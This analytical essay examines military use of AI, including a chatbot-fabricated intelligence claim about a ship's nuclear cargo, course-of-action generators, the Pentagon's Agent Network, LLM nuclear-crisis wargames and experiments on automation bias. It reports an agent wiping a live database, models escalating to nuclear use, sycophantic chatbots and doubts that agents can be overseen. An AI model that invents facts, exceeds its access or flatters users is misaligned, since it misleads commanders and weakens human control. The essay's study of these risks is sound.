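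Letting each office choose its own tools has some advantages. The Indian Express reports that people inside the system thought this left room for innovation. A second model also might not repeat the first one's mistake. The military could let offices use different chatbots and still require every report to state what a chatbot contributed and which original records a person had read.

It is uncertain how often such errors occur. One source told CNN that AI "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of those prompts were probably harmless office work, but if only one in a million had put a false claim into a circulated report, there would be 20 or more such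 reports.

### Four gaps in the public account

CNN could not determine whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a former senior official played down the difference, calling the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The two may well make similar errors, but the difference still matters to an investigator. The government can more easily obtain records from its own system, and an analyst who put secret intercepts into an ordinary commercial chatbot would also have caused a security breach.

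The real cargo is also unknown, so it is hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. If the ship carried ordinary consumer goods, the chatbot's claim about nuclear components was a gross invention. But a tired human analyst might also misread a part that has both civilian and nuclear uses, and in that case the main failure would be in the checking.

The published accounts mention commanders and officials but do not establish whether Defense Secretary Hegseth or President Trump knew about the planned boarding, which is the most important gap for civilian control. If they approved it, they acted on a false premise, and the remedy is to give leaders better information. If they did not know, officers came close to a confrontation with China without the political leaders who would have had to deal with the consequences, and the remedy is to make sure leaders hear about such operations.

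It is also not known whether anyone was punished, or whether the analyst realized the chatbot had made a mistake. In Feaver's terms, the analyst may well have been working, not shirking. In January, Hegseth had announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian personnel at all classification levels, and to remove bureaucratic barriers to their use. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes Hegseth promoting GenAI.mil as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents". The analyst used AI for much the same two tasks, although nobody has shown that the tool was GenAI.mil. Harsh punishment might make other analysts check more carefully, but it would also give them a reason to hide their use of AI, which would make errors like this one harder to trace.

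### How much four anonymous sources can support

The public account rests entirely on CNN's anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it, and some made it more dramatic. TechRadar reported in its headline that nuclear arms were on board, while CNN's sources spoke of components.

Four people agree on the outline, so it is likely that the military prepared an interception and that a chatbot contributed to the mistake. Their account is weaker evidence of how close the two countries came to fighting. "It almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and officials who dislike the speed of the AI program have a motive to stress its dangers. The Maritime Executive makes the more plausible claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

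The military has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer a news agency's questions, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. A defense official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

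China's state-run Global Times published analysts' reactions two days after CNN's report. One of the analysts, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned of the risks of putting speed before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

### Requests from Congress

In a letter, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and the Minab strike. They also asked about any similar undisclosed failures. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the letter relied on public reports and gave no further operational details, so it does not corroborate CNN's account. It also describes the Pacific command as having distributed the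 false intelligence, whereas most accounts say only that the original information came from there.

The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No office could guarantee that, just as none could guarantee reports free of human error. A more realistic standard would require that readers can trace each important claim to its source within minutes.

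In late October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited the ship incident in a letter about Trump's own use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They referred to reports that in December 2025 Trump had spent hours with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. Unlike the commanders in the ship incident, a president who questions a chatbot directly knows that a machine is answering, but can hear the answer without a staff member checking it first.

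Raskin and Garcia argued that the law on presidential records covers such exchanges. The National Archives has told agencies to keep records of AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions. If the analyst's office kept these records, investigators could compare the manifest, the chatbot's answer and the finished report to find out where the error entered and what the analyst could see at the time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says Democrats will be able to subpoena such records starting January 3, 2027.

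## Software that writes courses of action

In the ship incident, a chatbot supplied a false fact, but people planned the response. A course-of-action generator is software that does the planning. It takes a mission and a description of the battlefield, proposes several plans, compares them, and recommends one or a few to a commander. It combines filtering steps that staff officers used to carry out separately.

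COA-GPT, an experimental system presented in 2024, was an early course-of-action generator built on language models. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses it as a case study of how AI could fit into military planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* reports that such models write courses of action quickly, but finds that researchers rarely connected AI tools to the steps that military doctrine prescribes. The paper, by researchers at South Korea's defense ministry, its defense research agency and a university, proposes an untested design that covers the whole planning phase and shows in detail where a generator's options come from.

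### From an operation order to a shortlist

The generator begins with the operation order from a higher headquarters. A language model identifies the tasks the order assigns, their purpose, the desired end state, and constraints such as a river in the unit's path. It also infers tasks the order doesn't state. For example, a unit told to secure an objective so that other forces can pass probably has to secure the road to it as well. *Architecture* calls for more precision at this stage than at any other, because an error about the mission is likely to produce flawed plans.

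The software then builds a picture of the battlefield by overlaying maps of high ground, rivers, roads and weather. To place the enemy, it starts with a template of how enemy doctrine arranges forces, adjusts the template to the terrain, and adds the units that sensors have found. A generative model estimates where the remaining units are. These estimates could be far off if the enemy ignores its own doctrine. The finished map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

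In the example in *Architecture*, a battalion has to secure Hill 500 and Route 1. Two enemy companies and a platoon hold the forward area, with a weakened company behind them. The software combines possible routes, friendly forces and enemy positions into plans. According to the paper, current AI can generate all possible options from such data. That can only mean all the ways of taking Hill 500 with the forces and routes in the database. The order to secure the hill has already ruled out any plan that leaves it alone.

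A simulation then plays each plan against the enemy's most likely plan and estimates the chance of success and the losses. Testing against only one enemy plan can change the ranking. Suppose an attack from the north has an 80 percent chance of success against the most likely enemy plan but 30 percent against the main alternative, while an attack from the south has 70 and 65 percent. The simulation ranks the northern attack first. But if the enemy follows the most likely plan only 60 percent of the time and the alternative otherwise, the northern attack has a 60 percent chance of success (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) and the southern attack 68 percent.

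The simulation model would learn from doctrine, past battles, and plans that experts had judged best. An unusual plan might therefore score badly only because it has few precedents. Scores can also measure the wrong thing. Gallitelli recalls that the Pentagon under McNamara measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the measure effective. Gallitelli still accepts some numerical measures, citing research on 752 battles that supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates. But morale, leadership and the will to fight also decide battles, and nobody has found a reliable way to quantify them.

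Finally, the generator recommends the plan with the best combination of scores. In the South Korean design, it would also explain each score and show in which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. The commander keeps the final decision. The design leaves out strategy because strategy also involves diplomacy and politics. That limit is sensible for battalion software, but it means no step compares taking the hill with negotiating over it.

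### The Nellis experiment

The best-known test of such software took place in 2025 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. An article in War on the Rocks reports that an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were viable.

The times do not include the work a single vendor did beforehand to clean up the spreadsheets, put the data into a common format, and translate written material into a form the software could use. The software saves about 18 minutes per problem, so if this preparation took 16 hours, planners would have to use the same data for more than 53 problems before they saved any time overall. A headquarters that already keeps its data in order would benefit much sooner.

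Preparing the data also filters options. Imagine a report that a neighboring government will tolerate military overflights for a few days but not for weeks. If someone enters this as "overflight permitted", the software may propose a month of flights. The plan would pass every check on fuel and aircraft, but the neighbor might close its airspace in the second week.

"Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces. The planners' 48 percent suggests that software could help them avoid many errors. But a human staff would normally check fuel and forces again before briefing a commander, so the figure does not mean that half of the plans commanders receive are unworkable. Experienced planners also had to check the software's plans, which one operator called an "80 percent solution", for hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some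 of them unworkable.

The score also does not account for political aims. A head of government who wants to reopen a strait without starting a war could receive three viable plans for air strikes, each from a different base. Replacing one with a blockade would not raise the score, even though that would give the leader a real alternative. To measure that, the experimenters would have had to ask how much the plans differed and what each was meant to achieve.

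The experiment lasted two weeks, but the article draws on it to recommend reorganizing whole headquarters by cutting staff who produce information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it. Smaller headquarters are easier to hide and move, and the article notes that Army commanders often leave briefings with raw data instead of the analysis they need. But officers usually gain experience by doing the routine work first. If software does that work, a headquarters may eventually run short of people who can spot a bad plan.

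### A wargame at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame in which one team relied on a general language model. Officers in a course at the U.S. Army War College played the game, which was set in the Pacific, on July 18, 2025. The team could use Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Researchers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset, but the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

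The resulting plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, and one of them still replied, "The machine said it was okay." The players had been free to write other plans, but Wilcox and Metcalf write that this one had anchored the team's thinking, and that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

Donovan failed at handling resources, which the Nellis software did well. The results are compatible because the Nellis software worked from carefully prepared data. In earlier experiments at the college, language models had been unreliable at calculating, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one team in one game cannot show how often officers defer to such plans. Controlled experiments on machine advice are better suited to that question.

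### Agent Network

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a much larger project, Agent Network, on June 25, 2026. Its AI agents, software that carries out several steps on its own, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

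The Department of War says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action while people supervise. The first uses will involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials want a common network so that units do not have to build separate tools.

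Continuous scanning changes when planning begins. A staff usually starts developing courses of action after a commander or political leader asks for them. With Agent Network, an option may appear because software has detected something and rated it important. A commander who sees a strike option for a newly detected missile launcher has to decide whether to strike, even though nobody has asked whether the launcher requires a response.

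The announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight, but oversight may be hard to provide. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defense intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network and was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents. The official also said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told Defense One that agents can do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also described one that had wiped a company's live database.

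### Simulated nuclear crises

Generators built on language models may also lean toward certain kinds of options. To test for a tendency to escalate, researchers have had models act as national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their decisions depended heavily on how the scenario framed the crisis.

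Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

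In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, which begins with a limited nuclear strike on a military target. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, such as threatening to destroy major cities. The first figure may overstate actual use, because it counts every action above a certain point on the scale, including two that are threats or warnings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage in its headline for something milder, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures of some kind.

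The table shows how often each model reached the three highest levels, as a share of its 14 appearances. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of nuclear escalation.

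No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action taken was returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but after a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

### Prompts, deadlines and model versions

The rules of the game partly explain these results. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, models were told that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario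 may simply have been following its instructions.

Payne replies to a similar criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by pointing out that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The choice of model clearly matters, but comparing models under these rules cannot show how aggressive any of them would be under neutral rules.

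GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against the other models, and its median peak escalation was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won 75 percent of its games, and its median peak was between a threat against cities and a final nuclear warning. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with deadlines.

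The deadline games also used different scenarios, including the one about an imminent first strike, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Either effect is a problem for an office that tests a planning tool in a calm exercise and then uses it in a crisis, when the deadline will be tighter and the situation more alarming.

The results also date quickly. The Claude model was from May 2025, and all three companies have since released newer models. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern with confidence. The games are good evidence that a model's behavior can change sharply with the setting, but weak evidence of how a current model would behave in a particular crisis.

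### From a leader's choice to an adviser's list

A president is more likely to see options that a model helped write than to let a model choose among them. In Payne's games, the models chose from a list of 30 actions that included surrender, but an adviser has to write the list. A model that never chooses a concession may still include one when an official asks for a full range of options, and a model that is cautious when playing a leader may leave out a harsh option that the official wants to see.

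The models also played characters. One of the leaders was unpredictable, ambitious and comfortable with high risk, and both could win territory by escalating. An adviser normally has no such character to play and no territory to win. The results would apply more directly to a generator that kept only the options the model itself would choose. That tool would have shown no concessions, because none of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament was a concession.

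The models' explanations may be more relevant to advice than their choices. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". If a planning tool described an option in those words, an official might read it as a restrained alternative. The planners in Omaha also used the word "limited" loosely, for an attack with nearly 1,000 missiles.

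Researchers could test this more directly by asking models to draft options for an official, identifying which kinds of action are missing, and comparing the lists with those of experienced advisers. An exercise at the Army War College on July 1, 2025, came somewhat closer to such a test. Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and an AI tool also made a recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation. But the students had the whole exercise to refine their proposal, so the gap may partly come from comparing a first draft with a finished one.

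Tests on real conflicts are rarer than they may seem. *Architecture* describes experiments in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models analyzed the conflict between Iran and Israel, but the study it cites for them, Payne's, used fictional states.

### More plans or more choices

Supporters expect these tools to give commanders more options. Planning takes so long that the U.S. Army's 2023 planning handbook lets a commander who is very short of time order a single course of action. If software can draft another plan in a minute, lack of time is a weaker reason for offering only one. According to *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), the military's operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. The paper proposes AI agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight, test the assumptions behind each plan, and update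 the plans as conditions change. Tadross and Jonker write for Scale AI, which is developing such systems, and they describe what the agents should do but report no test results.

Their case has support beyond the sales pitch. Planners at U.S. Forces Japan had already used language models to write competing accounts of their command's purpose, and learned from seeing each one fail. Software also doesn't become attached to a plan, as a planner can after a week of defending it against another office. In 2009, Biden needed a four-star general's help to develop the option of sending 20,000 troops. With a good generator and access to the military's data, a White House aide might have drafted a rough version in an afternoon, and Mullen could not have blocked the option by refusing to forward it.

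Critics reply that more plans may not give the official more choice. A generator that combines five routes, four starting times and three force sizes can offer 60 ways to take Hill 500, but the battalion attacks the hill in all of them. A long list may even discourage people from looking for other options, because it seems thorough.

Thousands of simulations can create the same false impression. Suppose a plan succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated runs, all of which assume that a certain port stays open. The statistical margin of error is only about three percentage points, so the estimate looks precise. But if the port has an even chance of closing, and its closure would cut the plan's success rate to 20 percent, the real chance of success is 45 percent. Running the simulation another 10,000 times would not reveal this, so someone has to question the assumption about the port.

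War on the Rocks warns that as models improve, their more coherent plans can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. Coherent plans can also hide priorities, which was Denzel's worry about the orderly plans that models wrote in Japan.

The exercise on the cyberattack was a small test of whether AI counters groupthink. The students never mentioned Taiwan, an obvious concern in a crisis with China, and the AI tool's output did not include it either. A human facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot suggest considerations that are absent from the material they receive. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one session with one model, although the tool did fail to supply the missing idea in this case.

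Supporters and critics may both be right, depending on who is using the tool. More ways of reaching a goal help a battalion commander, who already has one, but a president often has to choose the goal, as Obama did in 2009. In the strait crisis, a generator would have to run separately for reopening the shipping lane, weakening the hostile navy and avoiding a war before the president could compare the results. Somebody with authority has to order each run, because a generator like the South Korean one takes its goal from the order it receives.

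### Initiative and interpretation

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) raises a deeper objection to the work that AI agents built on language models do before a commander sees any options. An older program might alert an operator when a vehicle crosses a preset line. An agent can decide for itself whether it has enough evidence, which drone to send for more, and when to consult a person, so it takes over some of the initiative that people used to have.

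The agent also interprets its orders. If a commander tells it to maintain air superiority over a sector, it may divide the task into surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then change the priorities when a new aircraft appears on radar. If its memory includes a radar pattern that preceded an ambush last week, it may treat a quiet area as dangerous. A commander who doesn't know about that pattern may not understand why the options have changed.

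Davidovic proposes that human control requires, at minimum, that human judgment be an important part of the explanation for what happened. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who receives evidence against a suspect from a police officer. The officer leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor makes the final decision to bring charges, but an innocent person faces trial mainly because of how the officer selected the evidence.

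This is Davidovic's answer to people who think a human decision at the end is enough. Others argue that developers and testers exercise human judgment before anyone uses the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that keeps changing its own smaller goals can end up far from anything they intended. She argues that human monitoring would not solve the problem either, because the agent makes too many decisions for people to follow without another AI system.

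The comparison with the prosecutor also applies to human staffs. Mullen tried to keep an option from Obama, and SAC withheld its planning rules from Kissinger. The comparison therefore shows how much power lies in selecting information, but not that software is worse at selecting it than people are. Davidovic's argument is more convincing for agents that run continuously and decide what deserves a commander's attention than for a tool that answers a planner's question and shows its sources. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents to combine battlefield data. The Pentagon seems to be moving in that direction. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

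Armed forces already expect subordinates to act on a commander's intent when they cannot reach the commander. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that commanders should treat AI agents the same way. By that standard, an agent that waits for instructions at every step is a poor subordinate. The article also argues that commanders should test agents on real missions and accept responsibility for the results.

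But commanders trust human subordinates with initiative partly because people's abilities are fairly predictable. An officer who can plan a division's attack can also read a map. The article shows that AI models are less consistent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who takes responsibility for such an agent cannot assume that success on the hard steps means it will get the easy ones right.

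## Experiments on how people use machine advice

If a commander cannot predict which steps an AI system will get wrong, the commander has to catch its mistakes as they appear. Experimenters test how well people do this mainly by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

In one of the few tests with military participants, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft using machine advice in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, the researchers kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

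### The West Point aircraft test

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practiced five times with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and couldn't see some of the aircraft's features. A supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it.

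The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The paper's summary statistics give overall rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but its analysis gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets. In both, cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

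The source of the advice made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of rounds after advice from an algorithm and 6.1 percent after advice from an analyst, and the figures for the public were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had finished its testing and 4.6 percent when it had not. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The researchers take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence. That habit would help in an office that labels its tools honestly, but it could not help in the experiment because tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong.

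Changing an answer can be correct, so the researchers looked separately at the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They counted following an algorithm's wrong advice as automation bias. Cadets did this in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. About half the advice was wrong, so cadets followed roughly 8 percent of the wrong recommendations and the public 18 percent.

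People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The crew of the USS Vincennes did so in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that their Aegis combat system had correctly identified as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports aversion in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias.

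That figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and an algorithm gave the advice in 44 percent of rounds, so about 519 of the easier rounds had an algorithm. The paper calculates its percentages from 516 rounds, so it seems to include almost all of these, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

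The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is a firmer result, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public. Each question had only two possible answers, so the public did little better than guessing, and people who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The cadets still made fewer errors in a statistical model that accounted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but neither factor predicted errors by itself. Selection into the academy, motivation or nationality could therefore explain some of the gap.

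### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn drew the public sample from their larger experiment, which they describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The experiment covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected that people who knew almost nothing about AI would avoid its advice, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between.

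The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after receiving an algorithm's advice. Familiarity is how much participants had heard or read about AI, knowledge is their score on two quiz questions, and experience covers programming and using AI applications.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
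| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve fits the prediction, but few participants were near the top of the scale, so the estimates there are less certain. The percentages also count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than over-reliance. Knowledge of AI did seem to help people use good advice. Among participants who had done worst during practice, those with more background in AI were more likely to accept an algorithm's correction of a wrong answer, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

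Confidence in their own ability made participants rely less on an algorithm's advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after receiving it, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. But advice from a human analyst with extensive training changed people's answers about 24 percent of the time, regardless of how well they had done in practice.

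Attitudes toward AI affected whether people used information about testing. Participants who trusted AI more than average followed a tested algorithm substantially more often than an untested one, but testing made little difference to those who trusted AI less than average. A certificate of reliability may therefore have the least effect on officials who distrust AI.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

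People may also follow advice selectively. In an experiment on public-sector decisions, participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias.

A repeat of the experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Following advice when it fits a prior belief is called selective adherence. The effect was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice, so replacing the algorithm with an expert would not have removed it.

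A reasonable overall acceptance rate can conceal selective adherence. An official who follows 60 percent of a program's recommendations may appear to be exercising independent judgment while accepting 90 percent of those that support a policy the official already favors and 30 percent of the rest. An auditor would see this pattern only after sorting the recommendations by what they advised.

### Israeli soldiers and American officers

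The aircraft test has a right answer, but little is at stake. To get closer to real decisions, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied choices that have no right answer. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information about the recommendation closed the gap. The paper reports no evidence of automation bias, which legal and ethical writing on these systems often assumes.

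This design measures reliance by comparing how often people accept the same recommendation from a machine and from a person. If they accept it less often from the machine, the researchers infer aversion to the machine. The comparison cannot show whether people accept too many strikes from both. It also does not show that the additional information improved decisions, because higher approval is an improvement only if the recommended strikes are sound.

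The result seems to conflict with the account of an officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. After Schneier (2026) drew attention to the experiment in *AI for Military Support*, one reader wondered whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching. Conditions in the war also differed, since officers had daily goals for finding targets and, in some units, permission to rely on the list. *What is Human in Judgment?* calls the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and attributes the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. An officer who would distrust the software in an experiment may still approve its targets quickly if ordered to.

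American officers also express conditional trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in October 2023 with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine scenarios that randomly combined nine features, such as the system's precision, its degree of autonomy and the civilian deaths it caused. This design lets a researcher estimate the separate effect of each feature.

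On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 in the scenarios with the highest toll. Officers trusted AI more under American or international regulation than under none. There was weaker evidence that officers who favored congressional approval for its use trusted it more.

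These officers were quite critical, but Lushenko measured their stated trust and did not test whether they would catch a mistake. The scenarios also told them how many civilians the system would kill, which officers do not know when they make real decisions. Although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, the officers rated the use of a new technology, not advice to a president. One officer wrote that AI should not make the final "GO/NOGO decision", which would still allow it to choose the options.

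### Chatbots and cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people's reasoning changes when they can question a chatbot and receive explanations with its answers. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answer is usually wrong. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

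Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, participants could choose to open a chatbot, and did in more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed over 90 percent of its correct answers and about 80 percent of its wrong ones, Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants without the chatbot were right about 46 percent of the time. Those with access were right 71 percent of the time when it gave correct answers and 31 percent when it gave wrong ones. Access also raised their confidence, even when the answers were wrong.

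By these figures, people gain from access if the chatbot is right more than about 38 percent of the time. With a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, they would average 67 percent (0.9 × 71 + 0.1 × 31). That is better than the 46 percent they scored without access, but well below the chatbot's own score, partly because people did not always consult it. Surrendering to a good model can therefore be a sensible way to solve puzzles, but it is also dangerous, because people were nearly as willing to accept the chatbot's wrong answers as its correct ones.

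Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. Shaw's percentages do not show this, because people who followed a wrong answer may not have noticed the error.

Washington Technology also describes a Princeton paper from February 2026 on sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with their users. The researchers found that a popular chatbot's default behavior affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Participants in the experiment on teachers had to pick out the advice that suited them, but a minister who hints at a preferred policy to a sycophantic chatbot may get support for it from the start. A second conversation could then look like independent confirmation even though it began with the same hint.

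### How much a reviewer helps

Shaw and Nave's participants resisted about a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers. If a reviewer catches errors at that rate and the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, then of 100 recommendations, 10 are wrong, the reviewer stops two, and eight wrong decisions remain. This leaves out correct advice that the reviewer wrongly overrules.

If *a* is the adviser's accuracy, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct advice the reviewer overrules, the share of wrong decisions is

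(1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*) + *a* × *r*.

The formula assumes that overruling wrong advice leads to the right decision and that overruling correct advice leads to a wrong one. The table applies it to an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct advice overruled | Wrong decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Catches a few errors | 20% | 0% | 8 |
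| Catches a few errors but is also suspicious of good advice | 20% | 5% | 12.5 |
| Catches most errors but is also suspicious of good advice | 80% | 5% | 6.5 |

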